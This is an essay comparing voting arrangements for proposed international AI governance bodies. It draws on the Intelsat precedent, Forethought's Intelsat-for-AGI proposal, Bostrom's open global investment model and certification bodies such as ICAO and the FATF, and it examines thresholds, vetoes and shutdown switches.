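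Equal votes seem about right for a body that only advises, and for one that offers training and coordinates policy. Magliveras raises the more serious possibility that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. If it did, a threshold that 18 of 38 members can meet would look too low, and requiring two-thirds of all members would be safer than requiring two-thirds of those present.

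### How Intelsat gave the United States a majority

The best precedent for weighted votes in a joint technology project is Intelsat, which owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its early history. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a network that would bring a quick success and also reach developing countries. Although it could have built the network alone, it set up a private company, COMSAT, to represent it, and in 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

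American officials kept the satellite talks out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state. They wanted each country's votes to depend on how much it used the satellite system. There was no satellite traffic to count yet, so the negotiators estimated each country's future use from its international telephone calls. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its calls to and from Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

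Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but other histories usually give 61%, which fits the rest of the agreement better. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, with existing members' shares shrinking in proportion, and Forethought reports that this kept the United States above 50.5%. A starting share of 61% would stay above that level, at 50.6%, while 60.1% would shrink to 49.9%.

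The United States held 61% of the votes, so a bare majority rule would have left the other members with no voting power. The agreement therefore required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, or 73.5%, for fourteen kinds of important decision. The United States kept a veto because the other members had only 39% between them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European country to pass these decisions.

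That gave the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc, a way to stall the project. For decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the additional 12.5% therefore fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply exactly enough votes. The Europeans could delay such a decision for 60 days and bargain in the meantime, but they couldn't block it permanently unless one of those three countries sided with them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

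An AI project could usefully copy the falling threshold for decisions that have to be made eventually, such as which contractor to hire. The rule is much less suitable for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because the members who want to wait may be right, and a threshold that falls with time favors those who want to act sooner.

### The 1973 agreement

The interim agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one. Everyone expected American dominance in satellites to fade, so the Europeans accepted poor terms for a few years in exchange for a second negotiation from a stronger position. The United States got speed and control over the early choice of satellite design, which it cared about most.

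The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Votes on the board still depended on use, now measured from actual traffic, but no member could cast more than 40% of them. Each member government also had one vote in a separate assembly. COMSAT stopped managing the network after a transition that ended in 1979.

A member with 40% of the votes can still block any decision that needs two-thirds. The 1971 text addressed this by letting the board pass an important decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their weights. A large member could therefore block a proposal only if at least three other governors also withheld their support. This is one of the more promising precedents for protecting a dominant state without giving it an absolute veto, because the state loses the protection when it is isolated.

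The bargain of 1964 would be harder to repeat for AI because it depended on a shared expectation that the leader's advantage would shrink. Forethought concedes that if American dominance in AI grows with time, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for a quick agreement. Its allies would have to worry that the second negotiation would never happen, or would go worse than the first.

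Votes allocated by use would also be easier to manipulate. A telephone call in 1970 needed two people who wanted to talk, but AI agents can generate huge amounts of traffic that nobody reads, so a member could gain votes just by running its models more. Counting the people who use the project's systems would be harder to manipulate than counting computation, and it would shift votes toward India, Brazil and other populous countries with little compute of their own.

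### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it includes a plain-English draft treaty, so readers can check what the rules would do.

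There would be nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would finance the project in return for equity, meaning shares in its ownership and profits, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
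| Other members and companies, for sale in stages | 23% |

Companies could own equity but not vote it. A country would be in good standing if it trained models above a computation limit only with the project's permission and didn't attack members. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52%, could make them alone. In the fusion project ITER, by contrast, even the largest partner lacks a majority. With 49%, the United States would have to persuade one ally. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, because it thinks the likely alternative is American domination with no treaty. That may well be right, but it is an argument for a large American share, not necessarily a majority. Raising the share from 49% to 52% would take away all the other members'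 power over ordinary decisions.

### Can the United States reach two-thirds alone?

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, what values to train it to follow, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and whether to change the treaty. The main proposal would also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix does not include this requirement.

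Companies can't vote, so it matters that the draft doesn't specify whether their equity still counts in the total from which the two-thirds is calculated.

| Equity that counts toward the total | Total | American share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% | The United States needs almost 15 more points |
| All except the 23 points on sale, if companies buy them | 77 | 67.5% | The United States passes major decisions alone |
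| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | The United States passes major decisions alone |

If only votable equity counts and companies buy all 23 points on offer, the United States has just over two-thirds of the votes. To reach two-thirds, it needs the votable total to be 78 points or less, so companies would have to hold at least 22 of the 23. Unsold equity also carries no votes, and sales would take place in stages, so the United States would start above two-thirds and stay there until other countries had bought more than one point.

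The total could be even smaller. The appendix offers countries in good standing a share of the profits but lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, so the reserved 10% may carry no votes. In that case, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes as long as at least 12 of the 23 points were unsold or held by companies.

If all equity counts toward the total, shares that can't vote would work like permanent no votes. If companies held the whole 23% and the reserved 10% had no votes, the founders would have 67 points and a major decision would need 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block it. Depending on how the undefined total is read, either the United States could run the project by itself or nearly every founder would have a veto.

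The test of six founders would prevent the first outcome. The United States would always need five of the other eight, and four reluctant founders could stop a deployment even if they owned very little. Anyone drafting a real treaty from the proposal should restore the test and protect it from amendment by votes alone. Under the current appendix, a United States with two-thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty.

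Countries outside the founding group would have no such protection. Together the founders have 67% of the equity, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a major decision. If they agreed, they could pass any such decision even if other countries held all the remaining equity and voted against it. China could join and buy shares, but its votes could change the outcome only when the founders disagreed.

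### What the reserved tenth is worth

The proposal divides the 10% reserved for the rest of the world according to both older principles, half equally among countries and half by population. If 193 countries were in good standing, each would get 0.026% from the equal half. India would get another 0.89% from the population half, for a total of about 0.92%, while Tuvalu would stay at 0.026%.

A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment in the project. Reserved equity is given without investment, so under a literal reading, holding it could never earn a seat. If the drafters meant more than 1% of the equity, India would still fall just short. It would pass 1% if another large country dropped out. Without China, for example, its share would rise to about 1.1%. India would also pass, with 1.01%, if the founders took no part of the reserved tenth.

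So the board would consist of the founders and a few rich investors. It might not include every founder, because the proposal doesn't divide the 15% among the eight. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2% and no seat. Lowering the requirement wouldn't help small countries much, but they could elect joint representatives, as groups of countries do at the IMF.

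If AGI became as profitable as the proposal assumes, a guaranteed share of the profits might still be worth more to Ethiopia than any number of votes. But the founders alone could decide by a major vote that a country was no longer in good standing, and it would then lose its shares, its profits and its AI-related trade. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

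### Switches instead of votes

Intelsat for AGI would also serve partly as an inspectorate, since its members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations outside the project without permission, and to accept oversight if permission was granted. The appendix doesn't list granting permission or changing the limit as major decisions, so each would need only a simple majority. While it held 52% of the votes, the United States could permit its own companies to train above the limit, or raise the limit until they no longer needed permission. Enforcement is listed as a major decision, but the United States could block any action against itself because it could vote on its own case. A clause barring members from voting on their own compliance would fix this. Granting permission would also have to become a major decision to stop the United States from approving its own companies' training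 alone.

Forethought's proposal relies more on hardware than on votes to guard against the American government seizing the project's data centers once they have produced AGI. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centers down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the key so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them.

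A voting rule can't stop a host from doing that, so the switches deserve more attention than the percentages. They also create a second voting rule that may contradict the first. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand, with almost no equity, could veto the entire project, and threatening to do so would give it a lot of bargaining power. If shutting down took several leaders, the number required would be the most important threshold in the treaty, and the draft doesn't specify it. The switches can also only stop the project, so they give Canada or Japan no way to direct it.

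### Buying shares in a company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by their host government, with shares owned by investors worldwide. The model requires no new intergovernmental organization. Governments would strengthen corporate governance and reduce the risk that the host seizes foreigners' shares. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but considers it more practical than a new organization modeled on Intelsat or CERN, particularly if AGI is close.

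This model moves the vote from governments to shareholders, whose influence depends on company law. One vote per share is common but not universal. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has controlled roughly 60% of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares. Under such rules, wide ownership would spread profits but not control, so a version of the model that aimed to share power would have to regulate share classes as well as who may buy shares.

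Even with one vote per share, votes would be distributed much as they would be at the IMF without its basic votes. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $10 billion, more than a hundred times Tuvalu's annual GDP. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could easily buy a stake, but Ethiopia could not. But nobody would have to negotiate voting weights. A country whose economy grew could buy more shares immediately, while China has waited years for the IMF's members to approve a larger quota.

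Shareholders also have a narrower interest than citizens do. They have a reason to want their AI company to make money, so a pension fund in Oslo or Abu Dhabi may favor a risky release that most people near a possible disaster would reject. The model leaves safety decisions mainly to the host government and any existing international agreements, so it would not settle who votes on inspections.

### Certifying countries

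The proposal closest to an inspectorate is the International AI Organization that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues modeled it on the organizations that set standards for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which checks countries' controls on money laundering.

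The paper describes certification and trade penalties in much more detail than voting. This leaves open how the body would decide whether to refuse a certificate to a powerful member, which is the decision most likely to cause a dispute.

The precedents suggest different voting rules for different steps. The International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 member states, which elect a Council of 36, with some seats reserved for the states of chief importance in air transport. The Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states object. States that can't follow a standard may report the difference. This procedure would be workable for AI testing standards because it gives the main host states a strong presence without giving any of them a veto.

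Refusing certification is closer to the Financial Action Task Force's practice of putting countries on public lists. The task force decides by consensus, but one objection isn't enough to block a listing. In February 2018, when the United States and its allies wanted Pakistan under closer monitoring, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly objected at first. China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections, and Turkey couldn't block the listing alone. An AI body that made decisions this way could act against a country even if one other member objected.

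It is much less clear that the certifying body could act against a host. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but rejected Ukraine's repeated requests that year and the next to blacklist it. Refusing to certify the United States would be harder still, because members would have to stop importing products their own companies depend on, and the United States might stop sending them chips in return. Under any voting rule, the outcome would depend on whether members were willing to accept these losses. If every member could vote on a refusal, states that import very little could impose a ban that would harm almost only the large importers. Also requiring a majority of the members that would lose the most trade would make refusals rarer, but members would be more likely to enforce them.
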